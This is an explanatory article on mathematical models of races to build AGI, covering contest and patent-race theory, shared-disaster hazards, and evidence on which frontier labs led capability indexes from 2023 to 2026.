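# Mathematical models of the race to AGI, and how well they describe competition between frontier labs

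## What a race model contains

A race model is a formal game in which several developers choose speed, spending or safety, and being ahead is worth more than being behind. Economists and AI researchers use such models to study the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The developers represent the frontier labs, companies that train AI systems at or near the highest current capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Most of the mathematics predates these labs and comes from work on firms racing for a patent, lobbyists and litigants who spend money to win something only one side can have, and states that arm against each other.

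Two beliefs about AI made it seem natural to borrow race models. One is that the first developer to build AGI will gain a great deal, partly because AI systems help with AI research, so a lead may grow over time. The other is that rushing makes AI less safe, because testing a system and learning how to control it take time and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems) that a lab could have used to get ahead. Anyone who holds both beliefs has reason to worry that every lab would prefer a slower pace but none will slow down first.

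At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard. Such public remarks are weak evidence about how a company will act, since they don't commit the company to anything, but game theory can handle the problem the two men described.

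### Players, effort and prize

Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example that someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only consider the rock's mass and the slope, while someone who wants to kick a person down the hill should consider how that person will respond. A player can be a person, a firm or a country, as long as it chooses among its options as if it had a consistent goal. In a race model the player is normally a whole lab, which is a big simplification because the lab's board, staff and investors may want different things.

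Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, builds a contest from five parts. There are the contenders, the actions open to each of them before anyone wins, and the prize. Then there is a contest success function, a formula that turns everybody's actions into each contender's chance of winning, and a cost function, which gives the price of each action. A contender who cares only about the average result has the payoff

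chance of winning × value of the prize − cost of own effort.

The prize is what a developer gains from arriving first or leading, beyond what it would have had anyway. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the prize from this baseline by giving every lab a value that it holds whether or not it wins, and adding the prize only for the winner. If a lab would be worth 300 if it won and 200 if it lost, the prize is 100, which is easy to overstate by counting the full 300.

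Race models differ widely in how effort becomes progress. The simplest contests leave progress out, and effort directly raises the chance of winning. In patent-race theory, research spending typically raises the chance of a breakthrough in each period. In Gan's model, compute raises an index of capability, and research speeds up as the index rises because stronger AI models help with it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm stops for good, so each firm chooses only when to stop.

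Models also differ in what a competitor sacrifices or risks by moving faster. In the classic contest, it spends more money. In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so using more for capability leaves less for the other two. Fudenberg and Koh leave out research costs, but a firm that continues risks a disaster.

### The basic contest and its equilibrium

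The best-known contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. It gives a lab's chance of winning as its effort divided by the total effort of all the labs, so a lab that supplies 30 of 100 units has a 30 percent chance. Corchón points out that the same fraction can also represent a share of the prize. The formula can therefore describe a market that the labs divide as well as one with a single winner.

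For example, two labs might compete for a prize of 100, where effort costs 1 per unit and both choose their spending at the same time. If the rival spends 25, a lab that also spends 25 wins half the time and has an expected gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Spending only 20 lowers its chance of winning to 44.4 percent and its expected gain to 24.4. Spending 30 raises its chance to 54.5 percent but lowers its expected gain to 24.5. Each lab's best reply to a rival that spends 25 is therefore to spend 25 as well.

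That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication". This assumption matters because an equilibrium can be worse for every player than an outcome they could reach by cooperating. If the two labs both spent 1 instead of 25, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 49. But a lab that knows its rival will spend 1 does best by spending 9, which wins 90 percent of the time and raises its expected payoff to 81. An informal agreement to spend 1 would therefore not hold.

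The prisoner's dilemma has the same logic. Police ask two suspects to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves two. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of two. A promise to stay silent doesn't change this unless someone can enforce it.

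Other games have more than one equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes one in which two players get 10 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matches are equilibria. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect the better one, though sensible players would presumably reach it. A race in which each lab wants to slow down if and only if the other does is a game of this kind. Labs in such a race would keep racing more because they doubt the other will slow down than because they want to get ahead while it does. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which of the two games the labs are in.

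### Why more labs spend more in total

If five labs compete instead of two, with the same prize and cost, each spends 16 and together they spend 80. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) gives the general solution for labs that choose at the same time. When that solution is scaled up to a prize of 100, each of n labs spends 100(n − 1)/n² and together they spend 100(n − 1)/n.

| Labs | Each spends | All spend | Each lab's expected gain after costs |
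|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The reason is easiest to see if units of effort are raffle tickets that cost 1 each, with a prize of 100. When two labs hold 25 tickets each, every ticket has a one-in-fifty chance of winning, so it is worth 2. Neither lab buys more, because a new ticket lowers the value of all the existing ones, and the buyer holds half of those. The buyer gains a ticket worth 2 but loses 1 on its earlier tickets, so its net gain is 1, the same as the price.

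If five labs hold those 50 tickets, ten each, a new ticket is still worth 2, but its buyer owns only a fifth of the old tickets and so loses just 0.4 on them. The buyer's gain is the other 1.6, which comes from rivals and exceeds the price of 1. The labs therefore keep buying until there are 80 tickets. A new ticket is then worth 1.25 and its buyer loses 0.25 on the old ones, so the gain is 1 and only covers the price. The more labs there are, the more of the damage from each lab's spending falls on the others.

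Each lab's own spending, however, falls from 25 to 16. In this model, more competition therefore raises total spending but lowers each lab's spending, so anyone who says of AI that "more competition means a harder race" has to specify which they mean. With very many labs, total spending approaches the full value of the prize, which economists call rent dissipation. Corchón also lets the number of contenders vary, with outsiders entering until the contest is no more profitable than another line of work. If a company could earn 4 elsewhere, five labs would enter.

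Real labs are unequal, and the formula can include these differences. Labs that value the prize more or have lower costs spend more and win more often, while some labs drop out. For example, a third lab that pays 2 per unit of effort would spend nothing against two equal labs that pay 1, because the effort would be worth no more to it than it costs.

Models can also adjust how decisive effort is. Tullock's general version raises each lab's effort to a power before dividing. At a power of 0, the prize is a pure lottery and no lab has a reason to spend; at one half, two labs spend 12.5 each; at 1, they are back to 25. At the far extreme, the highest effort always wins. Gan applies the same idea to dates, with each month of head start multiplying a lab's odds against a given rival by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1, arriving early gives no advantage. If it is huge, the model becomes winner-take-all,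 and the first lab to arrive gets the whole prize. Values in between make it winner-take-most, where a head start helps a lot but a lab that arrives later can still win customers.

### What the labs see of each other

In a static game, each player makes one choice without having seen the others' choices. In a dynamic game, players observe some of what their rivals have done and respond to it. Choices made at different times still count as simultaneous if no player knows what the others have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory gives the example of two firms that plan marketing campaigns months apart, neither knowing the other's plan. Similarly, if one lab secretly starts a training run in spring and a rival starts its own in autumn without knowing about it, a game theorist would treat their choices as simultaneous.

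A strategy in a dynamic game is a complete plan of play, such as "keep going until the rival stops, then stop". Players reason backwards from the possible endings to decide what to do now. This allows behaviour that is impossible in a static game, such as preemption, which means moving early to deny a rival the benefit of moving first. The first patent-race models were static and gave each firm a single investment choice, while later ones were dynamic and let firms watch each other's progress. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that certain patent races and lobbying contests are the same game. The first formal model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is static.

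Letting labs see each other's spending can change the total a lot or not at all, depending on how many labs are racing. In the basic contest, with two equal labs and a prize of 100, it makes no difference whether the second lab sees what the first has spent. The second lab's best reply to 25 is 25, and its best reply to either 16 or 36 is 24, so the first lab has little influence over it and no reason to depart from 25. With three or more players, Hinnosaar shows that those who move early and in view spend extra to discourage later players, who cut back by less than the early ones add. Five players who move one after another in full view spend more than 95 in total, compared with 80 when five players choose without seeing each other's spending. Even 24 players choosing without that information would spend less in total than the five who move in view.

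Hinnosaar therefore advises contest designers to disclose everything if the effort is useful, as research usually is, and nothing if it is wasteful, as in lobbying. AI research doesn't fit neatly into either category if going faster also raises the chance of a disaster. The result also applies less well to labs because Hinnosaar's players choose their effort once and cannot revise it, whereas a lab can raise or cut its spending after seeing what a rival does.

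### A disaster that hits everyone

In an ordinary patent race, a firm can at worst lose its money. Models of the AI race often add an event that hurts every player, including the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this event permanently cuts every firm's profits to zero, and in Gan's, a catastrophe at any one lab eliminates every lab's potential gains.

Modellers describe the danger by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event can also be a breakthrough, as in patent-race theory. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1 percent a month totals 0.12 over a year, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. Over five years, the same monthly rate gives a probability of about 45 percent.

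The effect of slowing down in a race model depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which accumulates with each increase in capability. Slowing down does not by itself reduce the danger from use and may add to it by prolonging the dangerous period, so the case for delay depends on whether safety research uses the extra months well. Fudenberg and Koh assume that all the danger comes from developing the technology and none from using it, so a firm that stops development can keep earning from what it has built without adding risk. People who accept different assumptions about the source of danger could therefore agree on every fact about the labs and still disagree about what a pause would achieve.

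Sharing the disaster also distorts each lab's decision about how fast to go. Suppose three labs each have 100 at stake, and one speeds up, adding one percentage point to the chance that all three lose everything. This adds 3 to their combined expected loss, of which the hasty lab bears 1. The other 2 are the hazard externality, the part of the disaster risk that a lab creates by speeding up but ignores because it falls on others. Losses to the public would be additional. Only the hasty lab gets better odds of winning the prize.

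### Four questions for any race model

Race models with all these components can lead to opposite conclusions, usually because they differ in one of four assumptions: what the winner gets, what a lab gives up to move faster, what rivals know, and what would make a lab slow down.

In the basic contest, spending is proportional to the prize, so doubling the prize raises spending by two labs from 25 to 50 each. If a unit of effort becomes half as expensive, each lab buys twice as many units and spends the same amount. On this formula, cheaper chips would speed up the race without saving the labs money. Besides a rival's spending, a lab may not know how far the rival has got, or whether it has stopped after promising to.

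The last question is the hardest because a lab can slow down for different reasons. It may decide that the prize is too small or that its own share of the danger is too large, or it may trust that others will follow. Gan uses "pacing" for any development slower than full speed; in a narrower sense, the word means advancing capability no faster than safety allows. A common rule, which limits development at every lab at once, might also force a lab to slow down. In the basic contest, such a rule would let two labs spend 1 each and keep 49, since neither could respond to the other's restraint by spending 9.

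## Patent races: how the economic models work

In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention, and the race clearly ends when one of them finds it and gets the patent. The others get nothing for the money they spent. From the late 1970s, economists built formal models of these races, mainly to find out how the number of competing firms affects the speed of innovation. The later, dynamic models let a firm drop out when it sees that it is behind, which greatly changes the predictions.

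### Buying a chance of success

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that spending improves a firm's chance of making an invention but does not guarantee it. A firm that spends x has a hazard rate of success, h(x), that stays constant throughout the race. If the rate is 0.2 a year, the firm's expected wait is five years, and if it has found nothing after five years, its expected wait is still five more.

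The firms' luck is independent, so their rates add up to a total, H. The first success arrives after an average time of 1/H, and a firm with rate h has a h/H chance of winning. This is Tullock's contest success function again, with hazard rates in place of units of effort. The only addition is that the prize loses value while the firms wait. At an interest rate r, a prize of V is worth hV/(r + H) to a firm with rate h. If two firms each have a rate of 0.2 a year, the prize is 100 and the interest rate is 5 percent, each firm's expected prize is worth 20/0.45, or 44.4, compared with 50 if there were no delay.

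Loury's firms pay the whole cost of their research at the start, so each has the payoff

hV/(r + H) − x.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply under almost the same title, changed only the cost. Their firms pay x per unit of time until somebody wins, which gives

(hV − x)/(r + H).

Here hV − x is the firm's average gain per unit of time during the race, and 1/(r + H) is the race's expected discounted length. If the two firms above each spend 8 a year, the race is worth 12/0.45, or 26.7, to each. Lee and Wilde also subtract a fixed entry cost, which affects whether a firm takes part but not how fast it works.

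### Why the timing of costs matters

The difference can reverse the answer to whether a firm works harder when it has more rivals. Suppose that h is the square root of x, so that doubling the chance of success takes four times the money, and that the interest rate is close to zero.

When firms pay at the start, a firm that raises its rate slightly gains aV/(a + h)² in expected prize for each unit of extra speed, where a is the combined rate of its rivals. The extra speed costs 2h per unit. Setting the two equal, with n identical firms, gives spending per firm of

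x = V(n − 1)/(2n²).

For a prize worth V, each firm spends V/8 when two compete, V/9 when three compete and 0.08V when five compete. With a prize of 100, two firms spend 12.5 each, as in Tullock's contest with an exponent of one half.

When firms pay as they go, extra speed brings in V − 2h per unit, but it also ends the race sooner, and the firm's place in the race is itself worth something, namely (hV − h²)/H. The firm speeds up until the two amounts are equal, which happens at

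h = V(n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The rate is V/3 with two firms, 2V/5 with three and 4V/9 with five, so each firm now goes faster as rivals join.

| Firms | Paying at the start: each firm's cost | Paying at the start: wait for success | Paying as they go: each firm's spending rate | Paying as they go: each firm's expected total cost | Paying as they go: wait for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 100 | 100 | 16.7 | 100 |
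| 3 | 11.1 | 71 | 144 | 13.3 | 56 |
| 5 | 8 | 50 | 178 | 8.9 | 30 |

Costs in the table are for a prize of 100. Waits and spending rates are scaled so that each equals 100 in the two-firm race with the same kind of cost.

A firm that pays for its research at the start invests less when a rival joins, because the same hazard rate is now less likely to win the prize. A firm that pays as it goes would do best to research very slowly if it had no rival and faced no interest, since slow research is cheap and the prize would still be available later. Each rival makes it less likely that the prize will still be available, so the firm has less reason to go slowly.

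The two models disagree less than the usual summary suggests, though. In both versions of the example, the invention arrives sooner with more firms. A firm that pays as it goes spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, but the race is so much shorter that its expected total spending still falls, from 16.7 with two firms to 8.9 with five. A study of AI labs could therefore find that competition raises a lab's yearly research budget but lowers its total spending over the race.

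Loury's result that each firm spends less also applies only to identical firms. A firm whose hazard rate exceeds the sum of its rivals' hazard rates and the interest rate does best to spend more when its rivals speed up. Identical firms cannot meet this condition, but one lab could if the labs were of very different sizes.

### Too much research, or too many firms

Two of Loury's other conclusions do not depend on when firms pay. For a given number of firms, each spends more on research than would be best for society, and when research has increasing returns at first, so that a very small laboratory is inefficient, too many firms enter. The first problem arises, as in the basic contest, because each firm ignores its rivals' losses. It shows up starkly at zero interest, where the firms lose nothing by waiting. Two of them spend 25 between them on a prize of 100 that one of them would have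 won anyway. (Loury's welfare comparison assumes that the public values the invention as much as the winner does, which is often false.)

Entry makes this worse because a newcomer also considers only its own prospects. In the example, where firms pay at the start, ten firms would still expect a profit of 5.5 each, so an eleventh would join. If there is no minimum size for a useful laboratory, entry never stops. If returns increase at first, entry stops once expected profits reach zero. Loury found that the firms would then be too small to use their laboratories efficiently. Lee and Wilde showed that this finding depends on firms paying at the start, but that too many firms enter either way.

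In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition to make the next invention speeds up research, possibly past the point that is best for society, while competition in selling today's product slows innovation compared with a monopoly. They also found that the market may choose research that is too fast and not risky enough. "Risky" here refers to the gamble on the research project itself, since none of these models includes a disaster that could hurt everyone.

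All of them also assume that only the winner benefits. *The Timing of Innovation*, a survey by Reinganum (1989), covers models in which identical firms compete, the first to invent gets the reward, and the rest get nothing and learn nothing. Assuming that the losers learn nothing is a strong assumption even for patents. Lee, of Lee and Wilde, points out in a 1978 thesis, *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development*, that a breakthrough shows other firms that an area of research is workable, and that they can then fill in what the inventor left undone. An inventor who keeps quiet to avoid this risks being beaten to the patent. If rivals learn this way, coming second is less bad than the models assume, and winning is worth less.

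### Which cost assumption fits an AI lab

A frontier lab has both kinds of cost. It commits to data centres years before it can train anything in them, and once they are running it pays for electricity, staff and rented chips for as long as it stays in the race. Lee and Wilde's fixed cost doesn't quite capture the spending on data centres, because it buys only the right to take part, whereas a bigger data centre makes a lab faster. A better model would let the hazard rate depend on both the compute a lab has built and what it spends each year to use it. The effect of an extra rival could then be in either direction.

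The effect of a new rival would then depend on when it appears. If labs expect the rival before they sign their contracts, Loury's logic suggests that each will build less. If it appears afterwards, the data centres are already in place and labs can change only their running costs, so Lee and Wilde's logic suggests that they will use the data centres more intensively.

Data centres also differ from the cost in Loury's model, where a firm loses everything it spent if a rival wins. A lab that loses the race can still serve customers from its data centres or rent them out, so it risks only part of the money, which makes racing cheaper. That part would be larger if demand for compute were low at the time. If the race collapsed for every lab at once, the data centres would be hard to rent out.

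### Races in which a firm can fall behind

In the models so far, a firm that has worked on a problem for ten years has the same chance of success this month as one that started yesterday with the same budget. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) argued that such a contest isn't really a race, because nobody can pull ahead. In the early 1980s, Reinganum let firms change their budgets along the way, but past spending still had no effect on the current chance of success. Vickers's Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), showed that if Reinganum's firms discount the prize as well as their costs, and the race can last long enough, they behave as in a special case of Lee and Wilde's model.

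Fudenberg and colleagues made the hazard rate grow with experience. In their simplest version, a firm's experience is the time it has spent on research, research costs the same amount each month, and a firm that stops cannot come back. A firm alone would expect a profit, but if two firms both carried on until the discovery, each would expect a loss. One of the two starts slightly earlier, and both know it.

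The late starter gives up at once, however short the other firm's head start. Suppose the early firm began a month ahead. Research loses money on average in its early years and makes money later, so the early firm will eventually have enough experience to break even by staying to the end, even if its rival stays too. The late firm will still be a month short of that point. It would quit then, because it would lose money by continuing against a rival that has no reason to leave. It can work this out beforehand, and the small chance of an early discovery doesn't cover the cost of the years in between, so it does better never to start. The early firm knows this as well and stays in.

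This is an extreme form of preemption. The late firm's chance of winning in any month would have been only a little lower than its rival's, but it had no way of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues make the general point that when a race can't be profitable for two firms, a follower stays in only if it has some hope of taking the lead.

The result depends on all of the conditions above. If there is enough profit for two firms, neither quits. The result also requires that neither firm can commit itself in advance. If the late firm could commit to doing research whatever happened, the early firm might leave instead, since it would face certain competition and an expected loss. A data-centre contract that a lab cannot cancel is a partial commitment of this kind. The lab owes the money either way, so quitting saves it less, and a rival that sees the contract has less reason to expect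 it to quit.

### How luck keeps the follower in

Fudenberg and colleagues then split the research into two stages. Each firm must make a preliminary discovery, which becomes public, before it can work on the patentable design. A firm that is behind can now get lucky in the first stage and take the lead.

Suppose the prize is 100 and interest is close to zero. In the second stage, each firm has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and pays 10 a year. A firm alone in that stage expects (0.5 × 100 − 10)/0.5, or 80, while two firms expect 40 each. In the first stage, each firm has a hazard rate of 0.25 a year and pays 12 a year. While both are in the first stage, competing is worth 16 to each, because the first to get through can expect the full 80. Once one gets through, the other can expect at most 40 from reaching the second stage. Its expected gain from continuing is then at most 0.25 × 40, or 10,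 a year, which is less than the 12 it pays, so it quits, even though it would have a one in six chance of winning the patent if it continued.

Both firms therefore compete until the first breakthrough, and then one drops out. In this example a head start makes no difference, because experience doesn't raise the hazard rate within a stage. If experience does count in the first stage, the follower may drop out immediately, hold on until a certain date, or stay until somebody wins, depending on the model's parameters. The reward for overtaking can also shrink as the race goes on, because a follower that makes the preliminary discovery early drives the other firm out, while later the other firm has enough experience to keep competing in the first stage.

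### How secrecy keeps the follower in

A follower can also overtake without luck if it speeds up before its rival notices. In the last model by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm must complete a known number of steps. In each period it can do nothing, take one step, or sprint and take two, which costs more than twice as much as one. A firm sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they are tied, each has an even chance of winning.

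In one example, the prize is 100, a single step costs 8 and a sprint costs 20. The leader has one step to go and the follower has two. If the leader were certain to take the single step, the follower would sprint to tie, spending 20 for an expected prize of 50. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted 12 by sprinting. Because each firm could exploit a predictable rival, both choose at random in equilibrium. The leader sprints 60 percent of the time and otherwise takes the single step, while the follower sprints 24 percent of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins about 5 percent of races, and its expected profit is zero.

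A follower two steps behind always drops out, because even if it sprints while the leader takes a single step, it will still be one step behind, and that position is worth nothing. When the firms are level and close to the end, both sprint. Firms that start level therefore tend to have a burst of expensive research until only one remains, which then slows to the cheaper pace. A bigger prize makes level firms compete over a longer stretch of the race and makes the leader sprint more often when its rival is one step behind, but a firm two steps behind still drops out.

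Halving the delay before firms see each other's progress halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes. As the delay approaches zero, the model returns to the case in which any lead is decisive. Better information therefore makes this race less intense, whereas it raised total spending in Hinnosaar's contests with three or more players. The results differ because a firm in a step-by-step race can avoid its remaining costs by dropping out.

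According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a small disadvantage doesn't always make a firm's position worthless. More than one firm can expect a profit if discovery is uncertain enough and firms take long enough to see what their rivals do. Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that the firms are equally good at research and know it. If a firm doesn't know how efficient its rival is, it may stay in the race for a while to find out.

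### What it means to be ahead

A firm's lead depends on more than its distance from the finishing line. Vickers, reporting joint work with the economist Christopher Harris, described a race in which each firm responds to the other's last move and nothing is uncertain. Usually one firm has such a large advantage that, except at the start of the race, it behaves as though it had no rival. Which firm has this advantage depends on their progress, patience and research efficiency, and on how much each values the prize. A firm that is slightly behind may have the advantage if it values the prize much more than its rival does.

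An established firm may well value a patent more than a newcomer does. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if a newcomer wins the patent, the two will share the market and earn 35 each. The newcomer would pay up to 35 for the patent. The monopolist would pay up to 65 to keep the newcomer from getting it, because competition reduces the total profit from 100 to 70 as well as dividing it. Vickers traces this argument to Gilbert and Newbery, who treated the race as an auction in which the monopolist outbids the newcomer. Reinganum objected that the conclusion may reverse when invention is uncertain, and Gilbert and Newbery replied that the difference came from the order in which the firms move. If there are several established firms, each may also leave it to the others to keep a newcomer out, although a joint venture could solve that problem.

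Harris and Vickers also looked at a race in which one firm only wants to stop its rival from getting the patent. That motive gives it some strategic advantage. This case is relevant to AI because a lab may say that it is at the frontier mainly so that less careful people aren't there alone, and governments may care more about denying another country a lead than about having one themselves.

Vickers then combined uncertainty with firms' reactions to each other. In one version, which resembles a tug-of-war, a firm wins once it is a given number of stages ahead. Both firms work hard when they are close. Once one takes the lead, both cut their effort considerably, though neither stops entirely, and the leader becomes very likely to win. In another version, the first firm to complete a fixed number of stages wins, and firms compete hardest when they are close together and near the end. Followers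 in these models slow down instead of dropping out, which seems more believable than the abrupt exits in the versions without uncertainty.

In a series of races, the outcome also depends on how firms compete in the product market between races. Vickers found that intense competition there can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead to firms repeatedly overtaking each other.

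These results would change if research could also cause a disaster. In the step-by-step race, a leader with a clear and visible lead slows down because it no longer fears being caught, which might be good for safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a shared disaster but, like *Racing to Ruin*, leaves out the direct cost of research. A follower in this model saves no money by stopping, and it races to catch up even in the equilibrium where the leader holds back for safety. Whether a follower gives up or speeds up thus depends heavily on how much it costs to stay in the race.

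### Evidence on rivals' behaviour

Before these models existed, economists tried to measure how market structure affects innovation, without much success. Lee's thesis cites a 1975 review by Kamien and Schwartz, who found the empirical results inconclusive and sometimes inconsistent. Lee suspected that one reason was the lack of sound theory behind the equations researchers fitted to their data. The later models support that suspicion to some extent. In them, a rival can raise a firm's yearly spending but lower its total spending, and can provoke a firm that is level but discourage one that is far behind. A study that measures only whether research increases with competition will mix these opposite effects together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites a later finding that the relation looks like an upside-down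 U, with competition encouraging innovation up to a point and then discouraging it.

Their own experiment tests behaviour within a race more directly. It matched 338 participants in pairs, and in each round they chose between slower, safe development and faster, unsafe development that raised their own risk of a setback. Participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Every round offered only these two options, so participants could not save money by dropping out. The result therefore shows how people behind in a race behave when they can't quit, and doesn't contradict the prediction that followers give up. The pattern also came from an exploratory analysis, done after the data failed to support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses.

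## Who has led the frontier since 2023, and what the lead has been worth

Competition between AI labs differs from a patent race because it has no obvious finish line, several labs sell competing models at once, and no patent on AGI stops a rival from using much of what it learns from a competitor's product. Patent-race models could still describe the labs fairly well if the leader stayed ahead for a long time or earned far more than the lab in second place.

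### No agreed finish line

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about whether it meets that definition. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* collects the objections. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but only with a layer of software that rival developers could not use. It scored 62.7 percent with the test's neutral software, and the organisers said that even a full score would not prove that a system was AGI.

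More importantly for a race model, no lab stopped competing. Within seven weeks, Google had released a new flagship model and Anthropic had one that matched Astra on a broad capability index.

The real finish line may be a system able to take over AI research, in which case Brockman spoke too early. A race can also have a finish line that the competitors can't see. Loury's patent model fits that case well, because each firm's chance of success is the same every month and no firm knows how close it is. The step-by-step models fit it poorly, because their firms decide whether to quit by counting the steps each side has left.

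### How to measure a lead

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can be used to work out who led and for how long. The index combines more than 50 tests because AI systems tend to reach the top of any single test within one to three years, so no one test can rank them over a longer period. A statistical model estimates each system's ability and each test's difficulty together. It can therefore compare two systems that never took the same test, as long as results from other systems link the tests they did take. A system needs results on at least four tests to get a score.

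The scale has two fixed points, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. It has no natural zero, so scores can be compared by difference in points but not by percentage. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. At that rate, a three-point gap is about eleven weeks of progress.

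### Many leading models, few leading companies

GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. By June 2026, Epoch AI had counted 17 leading models since GPT-4. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

That sounds like constant overtaking, but much of it was OpenAI replacing its own models. The same scores give a different picture when the count is by company:

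| Company in front | Period | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | March to April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | November to December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

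Google led twice in these 21 months, for about three weeks each time, and OpenAI led for the rest. Anthropic had led for 84 days in the summer of 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From this table alone, a reader might conclude that OpenAI had a durable lead.

But the lead was very small. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.55 and 155.85. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro stayed ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, although the plausible range for each score was more than ten points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro is also a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, which scored 158.63, so Fable 5 would have led if the index had excluded Pro versions. The scores also change slightly whenever Epoch AI recalculates them. In another edition of its table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads for two weeks in February and March 2026, a lead that does not appear in the record above.

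After June, more models were close to the lead. In September, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI researcher Lee, gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. By October 23, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra tied for first at 169, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 both at 166. Astra's own score had risen three points since September, so it is safer to compare models within one edition than across editions. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also changed the statistical method behind the index.

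In November both companies released new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #195* that the models tied on the ECI but that Astra scored three points lower on a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The two indexes had already disagreed in September. On the day Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on that index and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This lead depended on how much computation a user was willing to buy. Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 is ahead only at its maximum setting, and that at a more reasonable one it ties with its rivals at 62.

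Which company leads depends on the index, the field and the setting. Three companies were within three points of each other in October 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which one firm wins and the others get nothing. The pattern looks more like the series of races that Vickers studied, in which firms can overtake each other repeatedly if they compete mildly enough between races.

### How long it takes to catch up

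A patent typically lasts about twenty years. An AI lab has to rely on its head start instead, and the time others take to match its capabilities roughly indicates how long that head start protects it.

Among models behind the frontier, open-weight models have the best-measured lag. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

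The four-month estimate is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The true gap is probably larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their makers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and because closed labs don't always release their best models.

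The lag is similar in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

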